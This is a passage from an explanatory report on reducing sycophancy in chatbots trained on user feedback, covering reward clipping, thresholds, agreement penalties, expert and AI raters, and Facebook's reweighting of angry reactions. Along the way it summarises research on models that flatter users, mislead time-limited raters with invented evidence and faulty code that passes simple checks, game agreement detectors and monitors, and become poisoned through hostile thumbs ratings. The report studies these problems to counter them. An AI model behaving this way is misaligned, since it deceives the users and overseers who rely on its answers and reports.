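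The transformation also addresses a weakness of weighted sums, which let a very high score on one quality make up for a poor score on another. Wang and colleagues compare a balanced answer, which beats the reference 90% of the time on each of two qualities, with a lopsided answer, which beats it 99% of the time on one and 45% on the other. The raw scores add up to the same total, so training on them would favour neither answer. After the transformation, training favours the balanced answer by a factor of about 1.8. If the two qualities were approval and accuracy, in that order, the lopsided answer would be a popular reply that is often wrong.

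Wang and colleagues tested the method on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, with separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. For helpfulness, they set the reference at the 85th percentile of 64 sampled answers. For harmlessness, they used stock refusals such as "I can't answer that". They varied the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and at every setting the transformed rewards produced more answers that a separate evaluator model judged both helpful and harmless. With raw scores, quality fell once the model had drifted far enough. The theory behind the combined score assumes that, for a given answer, people's verdicts on the two qualities are independent, but a warm tone could easily sway both approval and perceived accuracy.

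The experiment did not involve thumbs ratings or sycophancy, and the transformation may help less there. It flattens the top of the scale, which removes most of the reward for extra charm, but it leaves the bottom steep, where an unwelcome correction would score. Suppose people prefer the agreeing answer to the reference 60% of the time and the correction only 30% of the time. Agreement leads by 1.25 points in the raw scores and still leads by 0.69 after the transformation. Naveed and Fain's participants marked down disagreement more clearly than they rewarded flattery, so a good part of the bias may lie in the region that the transformation preserves.

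Clipping has some theoretical support when users want different things. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, analyses how far the average benefit to users under RLHF with clipped rewards falls short of the best average any policy could achieve. Earlier work had found that this gap can grow exponentially as users choose more decisively between answers. The paper traces the exponential growth to a mismatch between the source of the rated answers and the model from which the penalty measures drift. The paper also proves that without this mismatch the gap grows only in proportion to users' decisiveness, which is the best possible result up to a constant factor.

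Production ratings are prone to this mismatch because people rate the deployed version while the developer trains a new one. The theorem also measures success by what users want, so a policy that agrees with users counts as good if most of them want to hear agreement.

### A threshold for approval

A developer could also give approval full weight up to some level and stop rewarding it beyond that. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes such a method for models trained on several rewards at once.

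They trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to write the next line in everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the line's wording matched a human's, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking or informing. When they trained on either reward alone, an average of other text-quality measures rose at first and then fell. They call the turning point a *proxy point* because beyond it the reward is no longer a useful stand-in for quality. The two rewards were correlated, and the best pair of stopping points differed from the proxy points found for each reward separately.

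The method replaces fixed weights with weights that change during training. Its main objective is to keep the model close to its starting point while bringing each reward to its target, the proxy point. A reward's weight rises while the reward is below its target and falls once it reaches it. In one version, weights could fall only to zero, and the intent score kept rising past its target. Another version allowed negative weights, which push a reward back down. It kept both rewards near their targets and performed slightly better.

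Both versions beat ordinary training with fixed weights, even though the researchers used as many trial runs to tune those weights as to find the proxy points. The version with negative weights also held up better when they trained for three times as long. Moving the targets 10% up or down made the results worse, so the targets need to be about right.

A chatbot developer might set the target at the approval rate of the version users already have. The weight on thumbs ratings would then fall to zero or below once the new version matched that rate. This is better than a fixed small weight because it doesn't reward the model for becoming more pleasing than its predecessor, however long training continues.

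However, the developer has to know where to set the target. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that every method they tried needs some access to the true objective, and they used automatic text measures in place of human judges. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) re-implemented the approach with a reward model built on a language model, and found the proxy point by checking scores against a "gold" model that stood in for the true objective. For sycophancy, the developer would need a trustworthy measure of it during training, and could then put that measure directly in the reward.

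The target also applies to the average over all prompts, so a chatbot could meet it while lavishly praising business plans if it answered coding questions plainly. Separate targets for each kind of conversation would partly fix this, but would require choosing many more numbers.

### Counting only the complaints

OpenAI has remarked that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, which suggests using ratings only to find failures. The reward would count a thumbs-down as −1 and everything else as 0, so a response that delights a user would get the same reward as one that only satisfies them.

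Users would still penalize answers that disappoint them. Suppose they click thumbs-down on 6% of corrections and 2% of agreeing answers, and the quality signal can't separate the two. Agreeing answers then score only 0.04 higher on the thumbs signal, and at a weight of 0.05 and $\beta = 10$ their share rises only from 20% to 20.3%. But complaints are so rare that, at this weight, the model would barely learn about real faults either. If the developer raised the weight to 1 so that the model learned more from complaints, the share of agreeing answers would rise to 27%.

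Developers can instead keep thumbs ratings out of the reward and use them to choose conversations for someone to read. A reviewer can see that a user clicked thumbs-down on a correct answer and avoid penalizing it, which a formula cannot do. This replaces the user's judgement with the reviewer's, and reviewers cost money.

### A cap on each user's influence

All the limits so far apply to ratings as a whole. A developer could also cap how many ratings from one account enter a round of training, so that no individual has much influence. The argument for this cap comes from research on deliberate manipulation.

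Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, simulated an attacker with only an ordinary user's access. The attacker cannot write the chatbot's answers, so they prompt it to flip a coin and give a true statement on heads and a false one on tails. They click thumbs-up whenever the false statement appears. The developer later trains on these ratings along with everyone else's.

The researchers used KTO to train Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 ratings, of which 200 were hostile. Some of the hostile ratings promoted an invented African animal called a wag. The model picked the false description in 5% of multiple-choice questions before the attack and 65% after it. Its scores on a general knowledge test stayed about the same, so a routine check of its abilities would not have revealed the attack.

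In a test with fake financial headlines, the number of hostile ratings mattered more than their share. A hundred of them had a clear effect, and even when they were mixed with 10,000 ordinary ratings, the model chose the false headline 73% of the time, up from 34% at the start. The starting figure was that high because the model often guessed wrongly about financial news. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the hostile ratings all push the model the same way, while ratings on other subjects push it in unrelated directions and don't cancel them.

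The attack was much weaker when the model had to write its own answer. Even with as many as 2,000 hostile ratings, the model went back to its original answers about wags and the stock market. In a preliminary run with 5,000 hostile ratings out of 10,000, it repeated the falsehood 16% of the time. Insecure code was an exception. After 200 hostile ratings, 60% of the programs the model wrote switched off a check that protects a connection from eavesdroppers. The researchers conclude that feedback can strengthen something a model already does more easily than it can teach the model something new.

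Models also tend to agree with users already, so these results give some reason to doubt that many unrelated ratings would dilute a consistent preference for agreement. But this is an inference from an attack on a small model, and ordinary users' preferences are much less uniform than an attacker's.

A cap on ratings per account would make the attack itself harder. If each account could contribute only five ratings to a training round, an attacker would need twenty accounts to contribute a hundred hostile ratings. The experiments did not include such a cap, and an attacker who can easily create accounts would get around it.

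Capping the number of ratings counted from each person would do little about people-pleasing. If three million people each submit one rating in a week, a cap would remove none of those ratings, and their mild shared preference for agreement would still fully affect training. A cap would reduce sycophancy only if the people who rate most often also enjoy agreement the most.

### How Facebook changed the weight of anger

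Facebook has a longer public record than any chatbot company of adjusting the weights on user reactions. Its News Feed ranks posts rather than training a chatbot, but the company also had to decide how much a click should count.

In early 2018 Facebook began ranking posts by a score called meaningful social interactions. According to Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN Business report on internal company documents, a like originally earned 1 point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without added text earned 5, a reply to an event invitation earned 15, and a substantial comment earned 30. Facebook then multiplied the total by a number for how close the two people were, such as 0.3 for strangers. Staff had chosen the weights in little more than a month, using surveys of over 69,000 people in five countries, data from past experiments and their own judgement.

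Facebook counted an angry reaction five times as much as a like. In November 2018, an internal memo reported that posts which drew negative comments got more clicks, and warned that some publishers would exploit this. Political parties in Europe complained, and one Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative. The Wall Street Journal (2021) reported that Facebook's data scientists blamed the heavy weight given to reshared material for making angry voices louder.

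In December 2019 all the emoji reactions had the same weight. During 2020 Facebook cut the angry reaction to 1.5 points, then planned to cut it to zero from around 1 October, more than two and a half years after the launch. The last step was not purely a technical decision, as a planning document from July describes a discussion with the communications team about whether 0 or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable". Gizmodo has since published many of the underlying files. Its index, *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself* by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, lists one on the planned 2020 changes and another on reducing the effect of angry reactions on ranking.

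Metz does not report what the cut achieved. But on the original scale, a post that provoked one angry comment of reasonable length would still have earned 30 points, six times what the emoji had been worth. Setting one weight to zero does not remove a tendency that another signal also rewards. A chatbot company that dropped its thumbs signal would face a similar problem if it kept training on users' side-by-side choices, or choosing between candidate models by how much people liked them.

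### What OpenAI has disclosed about its limits

In its two 2025 accounts, OpenAI doesn't give the weight of the thumbs signal in the April update, the weight of the primary signal it disturbed, or any clipping range, threshold or per-user cap. It also doesn't say whether the thumbs signal would return to training in a reduced form. Hillel and colleagues note that commercial systems may have proprietary safeguards that outside researchers cannot evaluate.

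The clearest commitment in either account is OpenAI's statement that it was revising how it collects and uses feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". That would help when people come to regret advice that pleased them at first, but it would help less when a user is still happy months later with a flattering answer that was wrong.

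## Subtracting agreement from the reward

Giving thumbs ratings a small weight works only if another signal gives a lower score to the answer that agrees with the user. An agreement penalty supplies that signal. During training, a detector checks whether an answer endorses a belief the user has stated. If it does and the belief is false, the developer subtracts a set amount from the answer's reward. For example, if a user insists that Mercury is the hottest planet, an answer that agrees might lose one point, while an answer that names Venus loses none. An answer that agrees with a user who correctly names Venus also loses none.

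### How large the penalty should be

Shapira and colleagues worked out the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement with a false belief. They considered every policy that agrees with the belief no more often than the base policy does, and looked for the one closest to the policy that ordinary training would produce. They measured closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Their Theorem 6 states that there is exactly one closest policy, and that a developer can reach it by running ordinary training with the reward $r - \lambda A$, where $A$ is 1 for an agreeing answer and 0 for a correcting one, and

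$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

Training reweights answers by the factor $e^{\beta r}$. Here $m_1$ is the average of this factor over the base policy's agreeing answers, and $m_0$ is the average over the policy's correcting answers. If training would boost the correcting answers at least as much as the agreeing ones, the penalty is zero and training is unchanged.

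In the earlier example, training at $\beta = 1$ raised agreement from 20% to 40%. There $m_1$ is 2.718 and $m_0$ is 1, so $\lambda = \log 2.718 = 1$. Subtracting 1 from the reward for agreeing answers makes it 0, the same as for correcting ones, so agreement stays at 20%.

Every agreeing answer to a prompt loses the same amount, so the penalty doesn't change the ranking among agreeing answers or among corrections. Training can still favour clearer or more complete answers within each group. But the right penalty depends on the optimisation pressure, $\beta$. In the variant where one correction in twenty earns 3 points, $\lambda$ is 0.33 at $\beta = 1$ and zero at $\beta = 2$, where the excellent corrections outcompete agreeing answers without a penalty.

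The theorem guarantees only that training won't make the model worse than its starting point. Yang and colleagues found that most of the people-pleasing in open models is already present at that point, so this penalty would not remove it. Raising the penalty to 2 in the example would cut agreement to about 8%, but it would also move the model further from the behaviour the rest of the reward encourages.

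### One penalty for all prompts

To calculate $m_1$ and $m_0$ for a prompt, a developer has to sample many answers, sort them into agreeing and correcting, and score them all. Shapira and colleagues consider this impractical at scale, and penalties fitted to individual prompts may not work on new ones. They therefore propose a single $\lambda$, chosen so that agreement doesn't rise on average across a collection of prompts that contain false beliefs.

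A shared penalty can keep the average agreement rate at the base policy's level without doing so for each prompt. Suppose that $\beta = 1$, the base policy agrees 20% of the time on each of two prompts, and agreement earns two extra points of reward on the first prompt but none on the second. Separate penalties of 2 and 0 would hold both rates at 20%. A shared penalty of about 1.3 also keeps the average at 20%, but the rate rises to 33% on the first prompt and falls to 6% on the second. If the first prompt is about medication and the second is about planets, the average hides an increase in agreement on the prompt where people-pleasing is more serious.

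Shapira and colleagues did not test either version. They think lowering agreement is fairly easy once a developer has a reliable detector, but they leave open whether a minimal penalty preserves more of the other benefits of preference training than cruder methods do.

### The first test, with a probe

Papadatos and Freedman (2024) had already tried a single penalty in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. They used about 400 labelled examples to train a *linear probe*, a simple classifier, to detect sycophancy from a reward model's internal activations. They then subtracted the probe's sycophancy score from the reward.

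A probe trained only on questions of opinion learned to treat any agreement as sycophantic. The researchers added examples in which a user says whether a film review is positive or negative, and labelled agreement in these as sycophantic only when the user was wrong. They also weighted the penalty so that it varied three-quarters as much from answer to answer as the original reward, which left the original reward with more influence.

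In the test, the language model OpenChat-3.5 commented on 300 poems that the user claimed to like or dislike. A reward model picked the best of up to 32 drafts, and the researchers measured how much the user's opinion affected the warmth of the comments. With UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on human and AI-generated preferences, this effect grew as the number of drafts rose, but with the penalty added, it shrank as the number rose.

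A preliminary run on 100 poems used Starling-RM, a smaller reward model trained only on AI-generated preferences. Starling-RM reduced the effect even without the penalty, and adding the penalty reduced it further. Some reward models may therefore need little correction, although Papadatos and Freedman could not tell whether the AI-generated data or the model's size caused the initial reduction.

Choosing among 32 drafts is an easy test because the drafts all come from an unchanged model. With reinforcement learning, the model could learn a kind of flattery that the probe doesn't detect.

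### Penalties in full training runs

Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, used an agreement penalty throughout reinforcement learning. The model wrote four answers to each prompt, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. Each prompt included evidence for one side of a question and a user asserting an opinion, first as a student, then as an expert, then as a Nobel laureate. In half of the prompts the evidence contradicted the user.

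The reward had five parts. Four rewarded the model for following the evidence, for answering as it would have without the user's opinion, for taking the side that contrary evidence supported, and for being correct on maths and physics questions. The fifth was the penalty, which subtracted points for hedging and for endorsing the user's opinion. Unlike Shapira and colleagues' version, it applied even when the evidence supported the user, so the other parts had to offset it in those cases.

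The researchers then removed one part at a time from the reward for Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. Without the penalty, a score for hedging and agreement rose from 0 to 0.29, well above the 0.07 that the untrained model had scored on opinion questions. Resistance to pressure barely changed, and depended mainly on the reward for answering as if the user had expressed no opinion. The penalty seems to have stopped the other rewards from producing vague, agreeable answers. The score uses almost the same formula as the penalty, so some rise was to be expected.

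On a separate test in which the user suggests a wrong answer, the full method cut sycophantic answers by about 16 percentage points in each of five models, but 53% to 64% of answers were still sycophantic. On ELEPHANT, the test of social sycophancy, the models validated users less and gave more direct advice, but they accepted doubtful premises and took the user's side in moral disputes as often as before. The reward contained no user ratings, so the experiment doesn't show whether a penalty would still reduce sycophancy if the reward included thumbs ratings that favor agreement.

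OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a related approach, in which the company scored the model's answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test conversations, GPT-5's main model scored 0.052 for sycophancy, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early live tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

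These are large reductions at a scale no academic experiment approaches. But GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, and OpenAI published no comparison with a version trained without the score. It also didn't explain how the scorer treats questions with no agreed answer, or report whether GPT-5 became less willing to agree with users who are right.

### When nobody can say whether the belief is false

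Shapira and colleagues' penalty applies only to false beliefs, so someone has to label which beliefs are false. This is feasible for facts about planets or school maths, but much harder for a user's poem, politics or plan to invest in a friend's restaurant. With no belief labelled false, the penalty would be zero in the conversations where ratings are most likely to reward flattery.

A better detector would not solve this. Li and colleagues argue that developers must first decide where support ends and sycophancy begins, because the same sympathetic sentence can be appropriate in one conversation and misleading in another.

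Mohsin and colleagues avoided needing a truth label on opinion questions by comparing each answer with the one the model gives when the user expresses no view. This detects the user's influence but not flaws already present in the comparison answer, so a model that praises every poem would lose no reward for doing so.

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) replaced truth labels with the *Bayesian Truth Serum*, a scoring rule for surveys whose correct answers nobody knows. The model answers the same true-or-false question many times, and with each answer it predicts how all the answers will split. An answer earns more if it is more common than predicted. If 60% of the answers are "true" when every prediction was 40%, each "true" answer earns $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.41 points, and each "false" answer loses 0.41. A second term rewards accurate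 predictions.

Under their assumptions, Mytsyk and colleagues prove that giving in to the user earns less reward on average than answering honestly when the group is large. In their main test, the share of answers that flipped under pressure fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Two methods that train on correct answers did about as well with much less computing. An honest answer here is one that matches the model's existing beliefs, which can be wrong. The test used factual questions, but for a poem the method could at best recover the model's own taste.

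### Answers that get past the detector

Shapira and colleagues warn that any practical detector will make mistakes, and that training against it may exploit those mistakes. Users often imply a belief without stating it, and a neutral reply can be hard to tell from a mild endorsement.

Even a small gap in the detector can matter a lot. In the 20% example, suppose the detector misses one agreeing answer in ten, perhaps because the answer builds on the false belief without affirming it. The penalty of 1 cancels the advantage of only the nine it catches. The table shows the effect of training.

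| Share of all answers | Before training | β = 1 | β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement the detector catches | 18.0% | 17.4% | 8.7% |
| Agreement the detector misses | 2.0% | 5.3% | 52.7% |
| All agreement | 20.0% | 22.7% | 61.4% |

At $\beta = 4$, a developer who relied on the detector would think that agreement had halved, when it had actually tripled. Checking the result with a different detector or with human readers would reveal the increase.

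Mohsin and colleagues ran into another kind of exploit in an early run. The model's answers shrank to fewer than 60 tokens (words or parts of words) and were often little more than a hedge. The four answers in each group then scored almost the same, so training had little basis for favouring one over another. The researchers gave zero reward to very short answers, added a round of supervised training beforehand and strengthened the penalty for drifting.

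Detectors can also penalize good answers. Mohsin and colleagues' hedge detector flagged phrases like "the evidence is mixed", which is sometimes an accurate summary. They acknowledge that their trained model could be too direct when some humility was appropriate.

### Learning to disagree too much

Training a model not to give in to users may also stop it from accepting valid corrections. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured separately how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects without evidence and how often it corrects a wrong answer when given good evidence. They used direct preference optimisation to train four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on examples of holding firm.

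On a fact-checking dataset, Llama 3.1 gave in to empty objections 33 points less often after this training, but it also corrected its own mistakes 54 points less often when shown a passage that contained the answer. Three of the four models learned to resist empty objections, but each became worse at using evidence on three of the four datasets, sometimes by only a few points. The fourth, Qwen3, rarely gave in before the training, and the training made it give in more often.

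Ma and colleagues did not use an agreement penalty, but one could cause the same problem. The penalty applies only to agreement with false beliefs, and the model has to guess which those are. If it guesses badly, the easiest thing for it to learn is to agree less with everyone. Even before any special training, the four models were 7 to 15 points less likely to accept evidence when the user presented it as their own view than when it came as a reference note.

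A model could also learn to disagree for show. It might open with "I have to push back here", dispute a minor detail such as the restaurant's opening hours, and then endorse the investment. A detector that checks for signs of disagreement could count this as a correction. Mohsin and colleagues found weak evidence of overcorrection in Llama 3.1, which became slightly harsher about work that users said was their own. They attribute this to the agreement penalty, but the difference was under two points on 200 prompts and could be chance.

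A developer can check for overcorrection by testing the model on users who are right. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) describes a test in which the user tentatively suggested the correct answer to 1,000 questions that a model had first answered wrongly. Models trained with the paper's method, which rewards careful reasoning, accepted the correction 65% to 80% of the time, while training models simply to be sceptical of users made them reject true information.

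The training data can also include users who are right. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) used 1,000 pairs of answers to trivia questions. The preferred answer corrected users who were wrong and agreed with users who were right, so that the model would not learn to disagree every time. Ma and colleagues tried a similar mixture of examples of holding firm and accepting evidence, which worked better than either kind alone. In 7 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, however, the two behaviours still did not improve together.

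## Replacing the user with expert or independent raters

An agreement penalty keeps the user's rating in the reward, then subtracts from it. A developer can instead ask someone else for the rating. If a user insists that Mercury is the hottest planet and the chatbot names Venus, the user may feel contradicted and click thumbs-down. An independent rater who reads the same exchange has no pride at stake and can check which planet is hotter.

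### Why a stranger may rate more fairly

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might prefer an answer that endorses a false belief. Raters may choose the answer that seems kinder to the person asking, even if they don't share the belief. They may also choose the answer that matches their own views, which the researchers call *self-agreement*. Self-agreement should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person usually holds the belief. The researchers therefore conjecture that this *author-coupled* labelling produces more sycophantic reward models and chatbots than labelling by separate people.

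In a made-up example, people who hold a false belief choose the agreeing answer 80% of the time, and everyone else chooses it 20% of the time. The model agrees with the belief in 20% of its answers before training, and the optimisation pressure is $\beta = 2$.

| Who rates the answers | Raters who hold the belief | Votes for the agreeing answer | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The people who wrote the prompts | 100% | 80% | 80% |
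| Strangers, for a belief that 30% of people hold | 30% | 38% | 9% |
| Strangers, for a belief that 60% of people hold | 60% | 56% | 29% |

Changing the raters makes training reduce agreement with the less common belief. Training still increases agreement with the popular belief, though by much less, because most strangers make the same mistake as the user.

Independent raters help even less if they favor answers that sound kind. If raters who know better still chose the agreeing answer half the time because it sounded more supportive, strangers would pick it 59% of the time even for the less common belief, and training would raise agreement to 34%. Independent raters help most when the bias comes from people preferring answers that agree with them.

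Another argument, from Williams and colleagues, is that a user's messages show the model whether that user is lonely, gullible or eager for approval, while it normally has no such information about a paid annotator. A model trained on annotators' ratings can therefore learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. Suppose that encouraging a reckless plan earns an extra point from 2% of raters and loses a point with the other 98%. A model that can recognise the 2% gains by encouraging only them, as the models in Williams and colleagues' simulations learned to do. If it can't tell raters apart, it loses 0.96 points on average by encouraging everyone.

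Williams and colleagues note an exception when annotators chat with the model themselves and then rate its answers, as the crowdworkers behind the public HH-RLHF dataset did. Their messages can reveal as much about them as a user's would, so paying people to play the user loses some of the benefit of independent raters.

Shapira and colleagues did not test their conjecture. The comparison by Bhattacharjee and colleagues is suggestive, because the two datasets with the strongest lean towards agreeable answers, Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, both had people judge replies to their own prompts. But the datasets also differ in their prompts, instructions and raters, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of authorship. A cleaner test would collect two judgements of every pair of answers, one from the prompt's author and one from a stranger, then train a reward model on each set and compare how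 much extra reward each model gives to agreement.

### Paid annotators

Developers trained reward models on paid annotators' ratings before they had millions of users. An annotator sees the prompt and the answers, often for only a few minutes. Annotators usually can't see whether the advice worked, and if a chatbot reports that it has booked a ticket, they may be no more able than the user to tell whether it did. Developers also have to pay for each judgement, so they can afford only a small fraction of the number of ratings that a popular chatbot collects from its users.

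The best-known early evidence on independent raters comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023). It analysed existing human comparisons and found that an answer was more likely to win if it matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities. It also tested whether people, and models trained to predict people's preferences, would choose a correct answer over a well-written one that endorsed a misconception. Both usually did better than chance at picking the correct answer, but sometimes chose the sycophantic one. An independent rater may know as little about the facts as the user, and then has to go by how convincing the answer sounds.

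Training on human preferences can make wrong answers harder for raters to catch. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people with limited time judge models' answers to reading-comprehension questions and programming tasks, before and after the models were trained this way. The trained models got better at persuading the raters but no better at the tasks. Raters approved wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming tasks. For example, the trained models selected or invented supporting evidence, and wrote faulty programs that would pass the simple checks a person was likely to run.

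Wen and colleagues' evaluators had no personal stake in the answers, but training still taught the model to exploit their weaknesses. Williams and colleagues expect users to be easier to exploit than outside evaluators, so they regard this result as a conservative guide to what training on users' ratings could do. Neither study compared users with outside evaluators on the same task. Wen and colleagues' experiment shows that independent raters need enough time and knowledge to check an answer, and a developer who buys the cheapest ratings may get raters who have neither.

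### Clinicians and other experts

A domain expert can recognise a mistake that a paid annotator would miss. This matters most when the user is least able to judge the answer, such as when someone describes delusions and the chatbot responds as if they were true. The user may be grateful for the reply, and a lay reader may find it compassionate.

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI reported that more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors had helped with its work on conversations about psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. They wrote ideal answers to difficult prompts, rated answers from different models and advised on what the model should do. Users' ratings are likely to mislead most on emotional reliance, since a person who depends on a chatbot has a strong reason to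 rate it highly.

Clinicians then reviewed more than 1,800 answers and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, depending on the category. This is good evidence that the newer model behaved better by professional standards. It is much weaker evidence that expert ratings work as a training method, because OpenAI published no comparison with a version trained without the clinicians' contributions.

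The clinicians also disagreed with each other, and any two gave the same verdict on an answer only 71% to 77% of the time. If every answer had one right verdict and clinicians made mistakes independently, 75% agreement would mean that each was right about 85% of the time. A majority vote of three would then be right about 94% of the time, at three times the cost. But some disagreements may reflect real differences in professional judgement, which more votes would not settle.

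Labor is a larger obstacle. If a clinician spent five minutes on each of the three million rated answers a week in the earlier example, the job would take 250,000 hours a week, or more than 6,000 people working full time. Experts can therefore rate only selected conversations, and developers usually extend those ratings to the rest with an automated judge that follows instructions experts helped to write.

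Experts also know less than the user about some things. A psychiatrist can tell that a reply reinforces a delusion, but not whether the user asked for a short answer and got an essay, or whether the reply addressed the user's problem. Many conversations also have no obvious expert. An accountant could assess the finances of the friend's restaurant, but the user may also be asking how to say no without ending the friendship.

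### AI judges with written principles

An AI judge is a language model that scores answers according to written instructions. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model reads two answers to the same prompt alongside a written principle and picks the answer that fits the principle better. The developer uses these choices, instead of human comparisons, to train a reward model. Other developers use a *rubric*, a list of what a good answer should do or avoid, and have the judge mark the answer on each item.

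The judge gets the same transcript as a paid annotator, and the developer can also give it reference material or a record of what the chatbot's tools returned. Using a judge is cheap, as the labelling of Tülu 3's preference data showed. A judge can also apply the same rule to millions of answers, and developers can mention sycophancy explicitly in that rule. OpenAI similarly used a sycophancy score as a reward signal for GPT-5.

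Shapira and colleagues see their analysis as support for this approach, because it traces people-pleasing to raters' preferences and an AI judge can work from rules instead. Their argument holds if the judge follows the rules, but the judge is itself a language model and may have learned to favour agreement from its own training. If a company trains the judge partly on users' ratings, some of the original bias may return. Neutral labels don't guarantee a solution either, because the experiments by Blank and colleagues show that a model can learn to give way from preference data that doesn't favour agreement.

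Judges that work from text have two further weaknesses of their own. A written principle covers only what its writers thought of. A model judge can miss faults that are obvious to the person with the problem, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues found with users' complaints.

The other weakness, which agreement detectors share, appears during training. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, point out that an automated monitor may work well at first but stop working as the model learns to misbehave in ways the monitor can't detect. They propose confining what the model learns from detected cheating to a set of parameters that the developer deletes after training. In tests on small models with simple monitors, the deletion also removed cheating that the monitors had missed. These tests covered only cheating at tasks, and the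 method may not remove flattery as cleanly, because flattery is much harder to separate from ordinary politeness.

### Telling the model how easily its rater is swayed

Since good raters will always be scarce, a developer might prefer to keep the weaker ratings and mark them as weak. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) propose adding a short description of the evaluator to every training prompt, including how reliable the evaluator is and how its judgement is likely to be off. At deployment, the developer instead describes a stricter evaluator than any used in training. The hope is that the model will have learned to flatter only evaluators described as easy to flatter.

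They tested this on Qwen2.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a one-digit addition problem and a user's answer, and the model had to decide whether the answer was correct. Rejecting a wrong answer always earned 1 point. Accepting a wrong answer earned $s$ points, where $s$, the evaluator's *suggestibility*, varied from 0.5 to 1.5 during training. Accepting a right answer earned 1 or $s$, whichever was larger, and rejecting a right answer earned nothing.

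In one version of the experiment, the researchers labeled every prompt with the evaluator's true suggestibility. In a second they shuffled the labels, and in a third they left them out. They trained nine models for each version and tested them all with the label set to 0%, a level that did not appear in training.

| Version | Wrongly accepted the user's answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4% | 52.6% |
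| Trained without labels | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Trained with shuffled labels | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Trained with true labels | 21.6% | 73.8% |

With true labels, six of the nine models learned to follow the label, while the other three stayed about as sycophantic as they were at the start. The average doesn't show this split. A method that fails in a third of runs isn't ready for a product, although a developer could at least detect the failure by testing the finished model.

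The reward in this experiment also favored honesty more than users' ratings might. Whenever $s$ was below 1, rejecting a wrong answer earned a higher reward than accepting it. If the values of $s$ were evenly spread, this was true for half of the evaluators, and the two choices earned the same average reward across all of them. This would explain why training without labels changed so little. It also means that the model with true labels had plenty of examples in which honesty earned the higher reward, and only had to extend the pattern to an even stricter evaluator. If almost every rater preferred agreement, the training data would contain few such examples.

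A second experiment, on political even-handedness, did use only biased examples. Harris and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 on answers written from strongly or moderately progressive and conservative viewpoints, each labelled with its viewpoint, then asked the trained model for answers under the label "UNBIASED". They scored how evenly it treated paired requests from opposite sides. The model trained with labels scored 64.8% for even-handedness, compared with 49.8% without labels and 49.4% with shuffled ones. The original model, without the biased training, scored 82.0%, so the labels recovered a little under half of the even-handedness lost in that training. A model from the same family as the one that wrote the training answers did the scoring, so Harris and colleagues treat the figures as indicating only the direction of the effects.

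To use this method with production ratings, a developer would need to know how easily each rater is swayed. Rough guesses might help little, since shuffled labels worked no better than no labels. A simpler option, which Harris and colleagues did not try, would be to label each rating only by its source, such as a user, a paid annotator or a clinician, and deploy the model under the clinician's label.

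### Learning to please the new grader

Replacing users with expert or independent raters changes which answers are rewarded, but the model might learn only to please a different rater. A chatbot that flattered users could instead write whatever satisfies a clinician or a rubric. As long as the new rater's judgement is sound, its answers will look the same as those of a chatbot that aims to give good advice. They will differ only where the rater is wrong, or where the model infers that nobody is checking.

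Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to measure this difference. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, define *reward-seeking* as the extent to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. They train two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as memos, news stories and style guides. One copy reads that the grader prefers a certain way of writing code and that users prefer the opposite. The other copy reads the reverse. If each copy then writes code the way its own grader supposedly prefers, the model is putting the grader's preference ahead of the user's.

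The documents have to describe a conflict between the grader's preferences and someone else's because models infer one party's preferences from another's. In early trials, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership and then taught it that European law favoured a particular coding style. The model inferred that the leadership would want to comply and adopted the style. A model that follows its grader's preferences might likewise be inferring, reasonably, that users share them.

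The researchers report the difference between the copies in log-odds, so that a change from 1% to 5% is not treated as trivial beside one from 50% to 60%. If $R_1$ is the rate of a behaviour when the grader supposedly favours it and $R_2$ is the rate when the grader supposedly opposes it, the gap is

$$\Delta = \log\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \log\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

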